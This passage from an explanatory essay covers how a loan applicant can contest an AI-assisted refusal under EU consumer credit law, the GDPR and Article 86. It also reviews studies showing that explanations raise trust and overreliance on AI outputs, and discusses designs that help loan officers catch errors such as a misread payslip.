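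For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 may matter more. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026, giving borrowers the right to demand a clear explanation, put their own view and have a person review the decision. These rights apply when an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if the decision is not fully automated. If the applicant's country has put the directive into force, this is the most direct route to a new decision, and Article 86 has a smaller role.

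### Which artefact answers which demand

No single document would satisfy all these rules.

| Demand | Artefact that answers it | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that a record is genuine | Signed, hash-chained log with an outside witness | Nobody has changed the memo since the refusal |
| Reliable methods (Rule 702) | Independent tests of complete runs | How often the whole system gets applications like this one wrong |
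| Reliable application to this case (Rule 702) | Provenance record and source documents | The reader turned 4,200 euros into 2,400 |
| A copy of the personal data (GDPR) | The data fields from the applicant's file | The lender recorded an income of 2,400 euros |
| The principles actually applied (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) | Repeated runs with altered data, summarised in plain language | Whether the system would have approved the loan at 4,200 euros |
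| The system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) | Approval record, risk memo and the officer's own reasons | The system recommended refusal, and the officer agreed |

The copy of the data is the easiest of these to get, and it may be all this applicant needs. Under the GDPR, the lender normally has a month to provide it. If it wrongly lists an income of 2,400 euros, the applicant can resend the payslip and demand a correction without needing an expert or knowing how language models work.

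### Explanations that comply without informing

A lender's explanation can seem to meet the legal standard and still not help the applicant understand the decision. The lender could follow the Court's suggestion to show how different data would have changed the result by writing only that 16 months in the job would have been enough. That is true, but it conceals the fact that the income figure was wrong.

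Huang and Grote's doubts about counterfactuals therefore also apply to the judgment, especially if the law lets the lender choose which change to report. The objection by Freiesleben and colleagues applies too, because even a correct chart of the factors behind the refusal may give the applicant no argument that the lender has to accept.

The same work suggests the reply that people can contest a decision with much less than a full causal account. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend rights to see the recorded features and submit corrected ones, which people can use without understanding the model.

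This reply is convincing for errors of fact, but it fails when the data are correct and the reason for the decision is unlawful, because the file then contains nothing to correct. A judge hearing such a case should therefore order tests before accepting a well-written explanation. In a dispute about a misread payslip, the same order would add expense and delay for little benefit.

### How explanations affect their readers

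Explanations can also change whether people contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales.

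| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the effect to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. People who felt the court had taken the trouble to explain itself found the process fairer. The effect on trust was large, but the participants only imagined their cases, and on average they still leaned towards an appeal.

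The results do not show that the explanations helped anyone judge whether a ruling was right. A general description of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation, even though it contained nothing about the person's own case. Fewer appeals save everyone time when the ruling is correct, but if the ruling rests on a misread document, the explanation has discouraged the person most likely to notice the error. A letter telling the loan applicant about careful checks by several specialised agents might discourage a justified appeal.

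The loan officer and the judge, by contrast, have to catch wrong outputs. Experiments give little reason to rely on explanations alone for this. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people assess reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

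A simple, fully visible model did not solve the problem either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model calculated its price were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. A loan officer with a readable scorecard might likewise check that the points add up but not check the income figure used to calculate them.

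Results with language models are similar. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A loan officer would probably find a link that opens the payslip at the right line more useful than another paragraph of reasons.

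The effort of checking seems to explain part of the difference. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. An income figure beside an image of the payslip meets that condition, but a two-page memo that weighs the income against eight months in the job does not, because the officer would have to redo the whole assessment to check it.

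Lenders and courts can also change when people see an AI's output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. The lender could hide the risk memo until the officer had typed in the income from the payslip. An officer who had just entered 4,200 would be unlikely to accept a memo that gave the income as 2,400, and the software could flag the mismatch before anyone signed.
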